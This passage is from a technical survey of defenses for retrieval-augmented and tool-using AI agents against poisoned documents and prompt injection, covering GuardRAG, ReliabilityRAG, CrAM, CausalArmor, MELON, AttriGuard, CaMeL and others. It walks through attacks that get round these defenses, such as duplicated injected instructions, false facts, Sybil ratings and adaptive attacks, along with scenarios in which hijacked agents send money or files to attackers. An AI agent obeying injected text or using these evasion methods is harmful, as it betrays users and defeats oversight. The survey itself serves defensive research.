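Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG with three and then five planted documents among ten. With Llama-2-13B, the attack success rate was 20–33% for three documents, depending on the question set, and 62–76% for five. With GPT-4o it was 24–30% for three documents, about the same as the 22–32% with no defense.

RAGSentinel also has trouble with several malicious documents. When Quan and colleagues planted four among ten, the attacker's answer appeared more often than the correct one. An honest majority of documents was therefore not enough to protect the answer.

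Jiao and colleagues' own defense, GuardRAG, treats close agreement as a warning sign, because documents written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted documents were more similar on average to each other than to the genuine ones. GuardRAG groups the retrieved documents into clusters of similar texts and scores each cluster for size, tightness and relevance to the question. It then removes the highest-scoring cluster with at least three documents. In the Schmeichel example, it removed all five planted documents, and the model combined the two genuine ones correctly. With three or five planted documents, attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time against both GPT-4o and Llama-2-13B.

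However, GuardRAG does not address a corruption budget of one. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the warning sign is weak when there are few planted documents, and the software never removes a cluster of fewer than three. They also note that honest documents may agree closely enough to look coordinated. When they added paraphrases of correct passages and no attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. For a question asking which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG removed four honest passages along with five planted ones and left only an apartment listing. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory.

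These errors make GuardRAG hard to combine with a vote, because GuardRAG may remove the honest documents whose agreement the vote depends on. An attacker can also keep the planted passages from being clustered by making them less alike. When Jiao and colleagues designed such an attack with full knowledge of GuardRAG, it succeeded 23% of the time.

### Voting during the search

RobustRAG's certificate covers only the steps after the search, and it assumes that at most k' of the k retrieved passages are malicious. Voting cannot help if an attacker's pages fill the search results, which is easier when one author can publish many pages.

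Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore moved the vote into the search. Their method, RAGPart, splits every document in the collection into fragments and computes an embedding for each fragment. It averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, runs one search per combination, and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists. Attackers often add a short text to a document to make it rank highly. Averaging dilutes this text's effect, and some combinations don't include it.

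The guarantee for an ordinary vote does not carry over to search, because a search returns several documents instead of one winner. An attacker must overtake the leader to change the winner of an ordinary vote, but a planted document can enter a list of ten by overtaking only the tenth, which may be barely ahead of the eleventh. A planted document that ranks tenth in every search would be in the final ten without ever ranking first.

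Returning only one document would restore the guarantee, but Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that this can make the search much less useful. It would also leave RobustRAG with too few passages to hold a vote. RAGPart can reduce the number of planted passages that reach a later vote, but it cannot guarantee that the number stays within k'.

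## Giving more weight to trusted sources

When every document has one vote, a stranger's forum post counts as much as the manufacturer's manual. Weighted voting gives better sources more weight, so one good source can outvote several poor ones. This makes an agent more accurate as long as nobody attacks it, but whoever controls the source with the most weight may be able to decide the outcome alone.

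### The most accurate weights

Suppose an agent asks several sources a yes-or-no question, such as whether an account number belongs to a supplier. It adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier one. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with finding the weights that produce the fewest errors. A source that is right with probability p should have the weight

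w = log(p / (1 − p)).

This rule is optimal if the sources err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand and the agent knows each p. If the true answer is yes, the probability of the votes is the product of p for every source that voted yes and 1 − p for every source that voted no. If the true answer is no, p and 1 − p swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the product of p/(1 − p) over the yes votes, divided by the same product over the no votes. The logarithm of this ratio is the total weight of the yes votes minus the total weight of the no votes, so the side with more weight is more likely to be right.

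Four sources that are each right 70% of the time have a weight of 0.85 each, or 3.39 together. A fifth source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, so it can overrule any three of the others but not all four. If it is right 97% of the time, its weight is 3.48 and it overrules the other four even when they all agree, so an attacker who controls it has captured the agent.

The formula is still correct for honest sources. The best source is right while all four others are wrong in 0.79% of cases (0.97 × 0.3⁴), and wrong while all four are right in 0.72% (0.03 × 0.7⁴). Following the best source over the other four is therefore slightly better, but only if its accuracy stays at 0.97. An attacker who controls that source can make it wrong whenever that is useful to them.

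### Capping the weight of one source

Let S be the combined weight of all the other sources. A source with weight w decides every case alone if w > S, so the loosest cap that prevents this is w < S. A source just under this cap can be outvoted only if all the others agree.

A designer may want the others to win more often, for example whenever sources with a share q of their weight agree. Their lead is then qS − (1 − q)S, so the cap must be

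w < (2q − 1)S.

In the example, S is 3.39. If three of the four weaker sources should be enough to overrule the best one, q is 3/4 and the cap is 1.69. The table shows the loss from each cap when the best source has an accuracy of 0.97. In the last column, an attacker controls this source and always votes for the wrong answer.

| Weight of the best source | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
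|---|---|---|
| 3.48 (no cap) | 97.0% | 0% |
| Just under 3.39 | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Just under 1.69 | 90.8% | 65.2% |

The looser cap causes only one extra error in about 1,500 decisions, but it gives little protection because the four weaker sources are all correct only 24% of the time. The tighter cap gives the same results as giving each source one vote. If all errors are equally harmful, the tighter cap is better than the looser one only when the attacker controls the best source more than about 13% of the time. If an error the attacker chooses is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about 1.5%.

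The cap has to be based on the sources that answer. If three of the four weaker sources don't answer, S falls to 0.85. No cap can work with only two sources, because each would have to weigh less than the other. If an agent has only two sources and they disagree, it should wait or find a third.

Berend and Kontorovich also study a simpler weight, p − 1/2, which can never exceed 0.5. In the example, even a perfect source would then weigh less than the other four, whose weights total 0.8. But this rule does not always prevent capture, because a perfect source would outweigh four sources with an accuracy of 0.60, whose weights total only 0.4. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture from numerical experiments that the rule is at most 1/16, or about 6 percentage points, less accurate than the optimal one.

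A designer who knows nothing about the sources' accuracies may do best to treat them alike. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) considers yes-or-no reports from a group that includes liars. For one standard measure of error, the best worst-case forecast comes from discarding the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest.

### ReliabilityRAG

An agent can easily use the ranking of search results as a measure of trust. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses this ranking to choose among documents that agree with one another. As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each of ten documents separately, and the software drops the irrelevant ones.

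A second model, trained to recognize contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The software builds a contradiction graph, in which each document is a point and a line joins any two documents whose answers conflict. It then finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them. For 20 documents, this means checking about a million subsets, which takes milliseconds. If several sets are equally large, the software picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. In Shen and colleagues' example, documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5, and the software picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. The first model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

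Because set size counts before rank, a planted document at the top of the results loses to two honest documents that agree, provided the checker detects the conflict. If only one honest document has the answer, as can happen with rare facts, the two sets tie, and the honest document wins only if it ranks above the planted one.

Reading the chosen documents together also brings back a risk that isolation had removed. An attacker could write a document that leads the model to the correct answer when read alone but contains an instruction to follow only when other documents are present. This document would pass the contradiction check and reach the final call in full. Shen and colleagues did not test this attack.

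#### The guarantee

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is free of malicious documents with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of documents k grows. The theorem assumes that the attacker corrupts at most one fifth of the documents. It also limits the checker's errors. If m documents are honest, then for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1:

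- the probability of reporting a false contradiction between two honest answers must be below μ/m;
- the probability of missing a contradiction between an honest and a malicious answer must be below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where e is about 2.718.

With 20 documents, four of them malicious, and μ = 1/4, these limits are about 1.6% for false contradictions and at most 25% for missed ones. The limit on false contradictions tightens as the number of honest documents grows.

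The proof also assumes that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. This is doubtful under attack, because wording that makes the checker miss a contradiction with one honest answer will probably make it miss contradictions with similar answers. The theorem applies only when k is large enough, so Shen and colleagues simulated smaller cases, again with independent errors. With a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones, malicious documents almost never entered the largest set until more than about three of the ten documents were malicious.

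#### Sampling from larger sets

Checking every subset would take too long for hundreds of documents, so for larger sets the software draws small samples. Each document's chance of selection depends on its weight. In the tests with 50 documents, the software drew 20 samples of two, and each document was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. The top document had about a 10% chance in each draw, and the last about 0.06%. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction graph compares these 20 answers.

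Shen and colleagues calculate that if malicious documents hold 10% of the weight, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the samples will contain none of them. Yet when they planted one document in first position, it reached the final set for 61% of questions. They note that many honest documents are irrelevant and drop out, which leaves the planted one with a larger share of the weight. On average, only 26% of the documents for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word.

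#### Test results

The table shows results with ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. Each cell gives the score with no attack, then with the planted document ranked first, then with it ranked last. The RealtimeQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and another model graded the biographies out of 100.

| Task and model | No defense | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
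| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 64 / 49 / 12 | 56 / 53 / 55 | 70 / 68 / 60 |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-4o-mini | 77 / 49 / 64 | 71 / 68 / 70 | 76 / 70 / 76 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o-mini | 81 / 66 / 10 | 61 / 60 / 61 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

ReliabilityRAG did best on biographies, where RobustRAG's keywords lose much of the detail. RobustRAG's 56% with Mistral-7B is well below the 71% that Xiang and colleagues reported for the same kind of question, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. With Mistral-7B, the extra steps increased the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

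With 50 documents, the attack's success depended heavily on the planted document's rank. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when that document came first and 1% when it came last. RobustRAG's rate hardly changed with rank, and it resisted the attack better than the weighted method did when the planted document came first. Shen and colleagues also tried weights that fall linearly with rank, which give the top document a smaller share. This made the defense slightly stronger when the planted document came first and slightly weaker when it came in the middle or last, the same kind of trade-off as with a weight cap.

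When the planted document is ranked low, most of the protection seems to come from the sampling. In one test, Shen and colleagues reversed the checker's verdicts at random. Raising the chance of reversal from 10% to 50%, which made the verdicts pure noise, reduced accuracy from 69% to 65% when the planted document was ranked last, and from 59% to 42% when it was ranked first.

Another attack exploited the checker, which rarely treats "A or B" as a contradiction when the honest answer is A. The planted document contained an instruction to answer in that form. This raised the share of cases in which the document survived the check from 61% to 72% when it was in first place. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when other documents supported it. A better-designed attack on the checker might do more harm.

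### Scaling attention by credibility

Another approach, *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies the weights inside the language model. It takes a credibility score for each document and rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It then multiplies the model's attention to each document by its rescaled score and adjusts the attention weights so that they again add up to one. The lowest-scoring document always gets zero weight, even if its original score was almost as high as the others.

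CrAM changes only some of the attention heads. Deng and colleagues chose them by measuring, on 100 questions, how much changing each head reduced the probability of a planted wrong answer. Changing every head worked less well and lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on the TriviaQA question set from 64% to 52%.

In the main test of CrAM, the model read four honest documents and one false one. With Llama2-13B on TriviaQA, CrAM raised accuracy from 28% to 60% when the credibility scores identified the false document perfectly. With scores from GPT-3.5, CrAM reached 56%, while removing the documents with low scores gave 54%. Across all the models and question sets, CrAM beat removal by only 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having good scores, and a real defender does not know in advance which document is false.

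Quan and colleagues compared CrAM with other defenses against the PoisonedRAG attack, using one planted document among ten. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, without a defense and with CrAM.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40 → 39 | 60 → 57 | 34 → 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 29 | 51 → 38 | 32 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39 → 27 | 61 → 30 | 34 → 19 |

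CrAM made almost no difference for Mistral-7B and helped the other two models moderately. RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate than CrAM in eight of the nine cases. Quan and colleagues explain that CrAM leaves the planted text in the model's input, where it can still affect the answer through the attention heads that CrAM does not change. When they planted two documents from different attacks, the attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 86% of the time on HotpotQA with CrAM, compared with 80% with no defense. CrAM also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually do not provide.

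### How attackers gain trust and use it

All these methods need a trust score from somewhere, and an attacker can try to earn or fake a high one.

#### Past accuracy

An agent can estimate a source's accuracy as the fraction of past questions it answered correctly, but a source with no mistakes then has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, even if it has answered only one question. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by starting with an assumption about how accurate sources tend to be. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, a source that was right k times out of m gets the weight log((1 + k)/(1 + m − k)).

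A source that answers ten out of ten questions correctly gets a weight of 2.40. After 29 out of 29, its weight is 3.40, enough to outweigh four sources that each have an accuracy of 0.70. An attacker could therefore answer 29 unimportant questions honestly and lie on the thirtieth. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this risk because the attacker chooses when to lie, so even a source with an excellent record needs a cap on its weight.

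#### Search rank and approved lists

Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it hard to reach the top of web search results, because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. But Zscaler found a fake documentation page high in the rankings. Shen and colleagues did not measure this difficulty in their experiments, because they inserted the planted document at a rank they chose. They had also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, and relevance is a poor guide to whether a page is trustworthy.

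An attacker can write text to look relevant. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) therefore gives relevance the smallest weight in its trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

Provenance scores come from a list of approved sources, and consistency scores measure agreement with the other documents. The software drops documents whose overall score is below 0.35. An approved source has a provenance score of 1, which gives its documents an overall score of at least 0.45, so they are never dropped. This protects honest documents, but also anything an attacker manages to post on an approved site. An unknown source has a provenance score of 0.5, so its documents pass even with a consistency score of 0 if their relevance is above 0.625.

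*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies relevance by reliability instead of adding them, so high relevance cannot fully make up for very low reliability. However, a reliable source that has been compromised still benefits from both.

#### Reputation

Agents that hire other agents may rely on ratings from earlier customers. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to influence a rating system like this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. A vetting agent sees what looks like a popular supplier with many independent endorsements, and the fake reviews drown out a real customer's warning. The proposed remedy is to tie every agent to an identifiable person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

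Manipulated ratings are already common in registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found suspected Sybil ratings for 81% of validly registered agents that offered a service. Among the affected agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspected Sybil ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

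Deleting suspect ratings may leave too few to judge an agent by. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that it would leave between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no ratings, depending on the blockchain. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The paper also warns that a score alone does not limit how much money a buyer may risk.

Ratings can be harder to fake if they depend on payments. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate a provider by following payments outward from the buyer's trusted contacts, so fake customers raise the rating only if they connect to that network. Using 66 million payments between agents, they simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that compares buyers' tastes. But the payments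 averaged only about nine cents, and an attacker might gain far more from one large fraudulent order.

An agent can also earn a real reputation and then cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies conditions under which reputation alone does not keep agents honest, and shows how financial penalties can change their incentives. For example, an agent could put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. To deter a fraud, the deposit has to be worth more than the fraud would bring in.

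#### A source's claims about itself

An agent shouldn't trust a source more because the source says it is reliable, since an attacker can say the same. If honest sources claim to be 99% certain in half of their answers and an attacker does so in every answer, the attacker is twice as likely to make the claim, so it should slightly reduce the agent's trust. If honest sources also always made the claim, it would provide no information.

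An agent that accepts such claims without checking them is easy to capture. A source that claims to be 99.9% accurate would get a weight of 6.91, more than the combined weight of eight sources that are 70% accurate. The same problem arises when a web page calls itself authoritative or a peer agent reports its own confidence. A trust score can help only if it is based on evidence the source cannot simply write itself, such as answers the agent has checked.

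## Checking what drove an action before it runs

Voting and weighting limit each source's influence before the agent decides. Some newer defenses instead let the agent read all the sources together. When it proposes a consequential tool call, such as sending money, they test whether the user's request or a piece of untrusted text caused it.

To check what drove an action before it runs, CausalArmor deletes one text at a time, and MELON removes the user's request. AttriGuard keeps every text but rewrites it so it no longer reads as a command.

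### How CausalArmor tests a tool call

Kim and colleagues designed CausalArmor to check only privileged calls, meaning those that write, send or execute something. Searches and other read-only calls run immediately. A privileged call goes through five steps:

1. A smaller "proxy" model computes the log-probability of the proposed call from the full input. It repeats this without the user's request, and then without each tool result in turn. Each drop is the removal influence of the missing text, in its logarithmic form. A proxy is necessary because many companies do not provide these probabilities for their own models.
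2. The software divides each drop by the number of tokens in the agent's output to get a score.
3. It flags every tool result whose score is greater than the request's score minus a margin τ.
4. Another model rewrites only the flagged results, removing instructions and keeping facts. It sees the user's request and the tool the agent tried to use.
5. The software replaces any reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses again. The new call runs without a second check.

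Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, Dana, the date of the budget meeting. The agent reads the calendar entry and proposes an email to Dana. In another run, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the calendar entry, and the agent proposes to email the user's tax return to the attacker. The numbers below are invented.

| | Email to Dana | Email to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with everything included | −6 | −5 |
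| Without the user's request | −46 | −8 |
| Without the calendar entry | −14 | −80 |
| Length in tokens | 20 | 25 |
| Score of the request | 40/20 = 2.0 | 3/25 = 0.12 |
| Score of the calendar entry | 8/20 = 0.4 | 75/25 = 3.0 |

With the default margin of τ = 0, the email to Dana goes out, because 0.4 is less than 2.0. The other email triggers cleaning, because 3.0 is greater than 0.12. A larger margin makes the test stricter. At τ = 1.7, the threshold for the email to Dana falls to 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the software cleans a harmless calendar entry.

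Dividing by length lets a designer use the same margin for short and long calls. At a margin of zero, the division makes no difference because it divides both of a call's scores by the same number.

The last step, removing the agent's earlier reasoning, matters because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claims. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. Injected text in the notice claimed that the agent had to make a payment before it could see the full file. Even after the notice was cleaned, the agent sent the money because its earlier reasoning still treated the payment as necessary. When that reasoning was also removed, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across all the tests, removing the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

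### What the probability bound assumes

Kim and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. For an agent that takes T steps and has M tools it could misuse, the bound is

T × M × e^−(β + γ).

It depends on two assumptions:

- Without the cleaned text, the agent would prefer the right action to every malicious one, by at least β in log-probability, where β is greater than zero.
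- The cleaned text supports every malicious action less than it supports the right one, by at least γ, which is also greater than zero.

An action's log-probability is its value without the cleaned text plus the support that the text adds. The right action's log-probability is therefore at least β + γ higher than any malicious action's, so each malicious action has a probability of at most e^−(β + γ). Summing over M tools and T steps bounds the total risk at MTe^−(β + γ). With five tools and ten steps, β + γ = 10 limits the risk to about 0.2%, but β + γ = 3 gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the risk.

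The formal claim depends entirely on these assumptions, and the second is effectively that the cleaning worked. Kim and colleagues show that cleaning usually reduces the injected text's influence and restores the request's. They do not estimate β or γ, so the bound gives no figure for a real agent.

The bound also does not cover attacks that the margin test misses. If the test flags nothing, there is no cleaned text to favor the right action, so the second assumption cannot hold. The case for CausalArmor therefore depends on its experimental results.

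### Rerunning the agent instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same observation, that a hijacked agent's next tool call depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. Its software runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral request, such as summarizing the content. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, and the software stops the whole task.

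A hijacked agent may finish part of the user's task before starting the attacker's, but in the second run it has no user task to do first. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call from the second run and compares each new call from the first run with all of them. It ignores the text around the calls, which often differs between runs. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 17%.

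*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request in the second run and changes the tool results. A model rewrites structured data as plain sentences and turns commands into descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The second run repeats the agent's earlier actions exactly, so only the rewriting can change what the agent does next.

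If the agent still proposes the same call, the call runs. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. Otherwise the software blocks that one call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The main run always reads the original text, because rewriting can lose details. In tests without attacks, the agent completed 62% of tasks when it worked only from the rewritten text, compared with 71% for the full method.

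### Results on AgentDojo

All three teams tested their defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Later versions have more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email. Ordinary code then checks what changed, for example whether money moved, so the grader is not itself vulnerable to injection.

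The table gives each paper's own results, first without the defense and then with it. Attack success and task completion are percentages. The results under attack are averages over the three or four attack wordings each team used.

| Defense and model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 → 0.5 | 54 → 56 | 44 → 53 | 1.3 times the running time with no attack, 1.9 times under attack |
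| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 → 0 | 58 → 67 | 43 → 52 | 2.8 times the running time under attack |
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16 → 0.2 | 80 → 68 | 69 → 59 | about twice the API cost |

CausalArmor needs less computation because it tests only privileged calls and cleans only flagged text. But when there was no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 89% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 93% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

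Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SpanGuard*, compared all three on the same models and six attack wordings. They were promoting their own defense, but had no obvious reason to favor any of these three over the others. Each cell gives three percentages, in this order: attack success, tasks completed under attack, and tasks completed with no attack.

| Defense | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
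| None | 31 / 74 / 74 | 25 / 60 / 44 |
| CausalArmor | 3.3 / 83 / 73 | 2.7 / 63 / 38 |
| AttriGuard | 2.9 / 72 / 64 | 8.1 / 67 / 44 |
| MELON | 0.6 / 53 / 65 | 0.2 / 53 / 37 |

MELON stopped the most attacks but completed the fewest tasks under attack, as expected, since it ends the task when it raises an alarm. AttriGuard's result with Llama was 8.1%, whereas He and colleagues reported 0% for the same model. They had removed 62 of the 944 test cases because they considered them outside AttriGuard's scope, which may explain part of the difference.

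Results for the same defense also vary a lot between teams. With this Llama model, the average attack success rate against MELON was 0.2% in Wang and colleagues' test, 1.3% in MELON's own paper and 10.5% in He and colleagues' test. A small difference between two defenses is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### When a document is supposed to decide

If a user asks an agent to do what an email says, the email should determine the agent's action, but a test that checks whether one document dominated the decision will still raise an alarm.

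This explains all nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o, out of 97 tasks run without an attack. In each one, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases carry real risks because the user had not checked the instructions. AttriGuard does not aim to handle such cases. If an attacker can edit a to-do list that the user has told the agent to complete, the attacker can add an item.

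CausalArmor may also flag ordinary payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains a 16-digit account number. Without the invoice, the proxy model would have only a one-in-ten chance of predicting each digit, which lowers the log-probability of the payment by about 37 (16 × ln 10). Deleting the user's request may lower it by less, because an invoice already suggests a payment. The invoice would then have more measured influence than the request, even though the user wanted the payment. Kim and colleagues found that the request usually has more influence in harmless runs. A flag also leads only to cleaning, so the payment can still go through, but that depends on whether the cleaning model can distinguish the instructions the user wanted followed from the ones an attacker added.

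An email alone may not contain enough information to decide whether an agent should act on it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause. Classifiers that read only the email did little better than chance at telling them apart, and whether the agent should act depended on what the user had authorized.

Benchmarks can make these defenses look better than they are when few tasks require the agent to act on instructions in third-party content. Li and Wen (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that existing benchmarks lack helpful instructions from third parties. They built 60 tasks that include such instructions and tested ten defenses. Almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the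 content the agent reads determine which action to take.

A false fact can get past all three checks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who wants to transfer money only if an account holds more than $5,000. An attacker writes a false balance into a transaction description, and the agent makes the transfer. CausalArmor's cleaning and AttriGuard's rewriting aim to preserve facts, so the false balance would probably survive both. The false balance also gives the agent no instruction to follow in MELON's second run.

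Checks that run before a tool call also cannot catch attacks that don't need one. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed, and in 73% of them the agent achieved the attacker's goal through its written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

### Two texts that hide each other

CausalArmor's deletion test can miss an instruction that appears more than once, a weakness the other two defenses avoid. Suppose the attacker in the calendar example puts the same instruction in two entries, which the agent reads with separate tool calls. As with the repeated facts that Yuan and colleagues studied, deleting one copy changes little. If the log-probability falls only from −5 to −5.5, each entry scores 0.5/25 = 0.02. The request still scores 0.12, so with a margin of zero the agent sends the email to the attacker.

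*CiteShade* (2026), which uses deletion to check citations in generated answers, describes this as a known failure of the method when several sources jointly determine an output. An attacker may need to control only one source, such as an email account that can send two messages.

A positive margin can help. At τ = 0.2, the threshold for the email to the attacker becomes −0.08, so the software cleans both entries, while the email to Dana still passes. But the software would also clean every other tool result that scores above −0.08 for that call, which brings back some of the drawbacks of cleaning everything.

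Kim and colleagues discuss a different attack, which splits the instruction across several texts. If the agent needs every part, deleting any one makes the call less likely, so each part can have a high score. In their examples, one text still dominated when the agent made the harmful call. These examples do not show that the test can detect copies of an instruction when any one copy is enough to cause the call. Kim and colleagues suggest deleting groups of texts as future work. MELON and AttriGuard avoid the problem with copies by keeping or rewriting all the tool results together, so they cannot identify which text caused the call.

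### Adaptive attacks

The results so far come from attacks with fixed wording. An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defense, either by studying the defense or by trying many versions and keeping the ones that succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that any one specific attack is easy to stop, even with a weak defense, and they intended others to add adaptive attacks to AgentDojo.

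In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Zhan and colleagues had earlier broken all eight injection defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

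These attacks do not always require inside knowledge. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, then let 28% through. Of the five defenses that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent held up. It restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request.

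MELON did badly in adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defense and 95% when the attacker did. An adaptation of the same method by He and colleagues succeeded against MELON in 82% of cases, and in 90% with more attempts. In another adaptive test, on questions about documents, *MINE* (2026) found that MELON kept attack success low only by discarding the documents, and fewer than 10% of its answers were correct.

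AttriGuard did much better in the test in its own paper, which used the stricter setting. The attacker knew how the defense worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama-3.3-70B, and raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase the Gemini figure. In every successful attack, the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a normal part of the user's task. With only four successes in 61 cases, the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The test used automated search and did not include human attackers, who did best in Nasr and colleagues' study.

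The evidence for CausalArmor is weaker because Kim and colleagues do not describe testing it against an attacker that knew about its margin test or searched for ways around it. They used DoomArena, where an attacking model reads a customer's conversation with a shopping agent and rewrites the product catalog in response. CausalArmor lowered attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%, while the share of tasks completed with no attack fell only from 74% to 71%. Without a defense, the same model had resisted about 95% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, so a fixed test can miss serious weaknesses. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone and recommend also limiting what the agent's tools can do and asking the user to confirm risky actions.

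## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

An agent can choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An email or web page can then supply a value, such as an address or a date, but cannot add an action. CausalArmor, MELON and AttriGuard instead let the agent read untrusted text first, and they then look for signs that the text caused an action.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) states the principle that untrusted content may influence data flow (the values that pass between steps) but not control flow (which steps run and in what order). If a plan has no conditions, its sequence of tool calls stays the same whatever the untrusted sources contain, so their replacement influence on that sequence is zero, even if an attacker controls all of them. If the plan has conditions, a source can influence the agent's choice only among paths that the planner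 wrote beforehand.

### How CaMeL sends a file

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the original paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

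1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address. The program can require the second answer to have the form of an email address.
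4. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes. Anything the program computes from them inherits this provenance label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the policy might always allow reading notes, but allow sending a document only to an address the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the software can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes, adding an order to forward the user's inbox and replacing Bob's address with their own. The order does nothing, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox. But the quarantined model may return the false address. Under the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023, the agent would then send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy check blocks that email. Bob's real address also fails the check if he is a new contact, so the user has to decide whether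 it is genuine.

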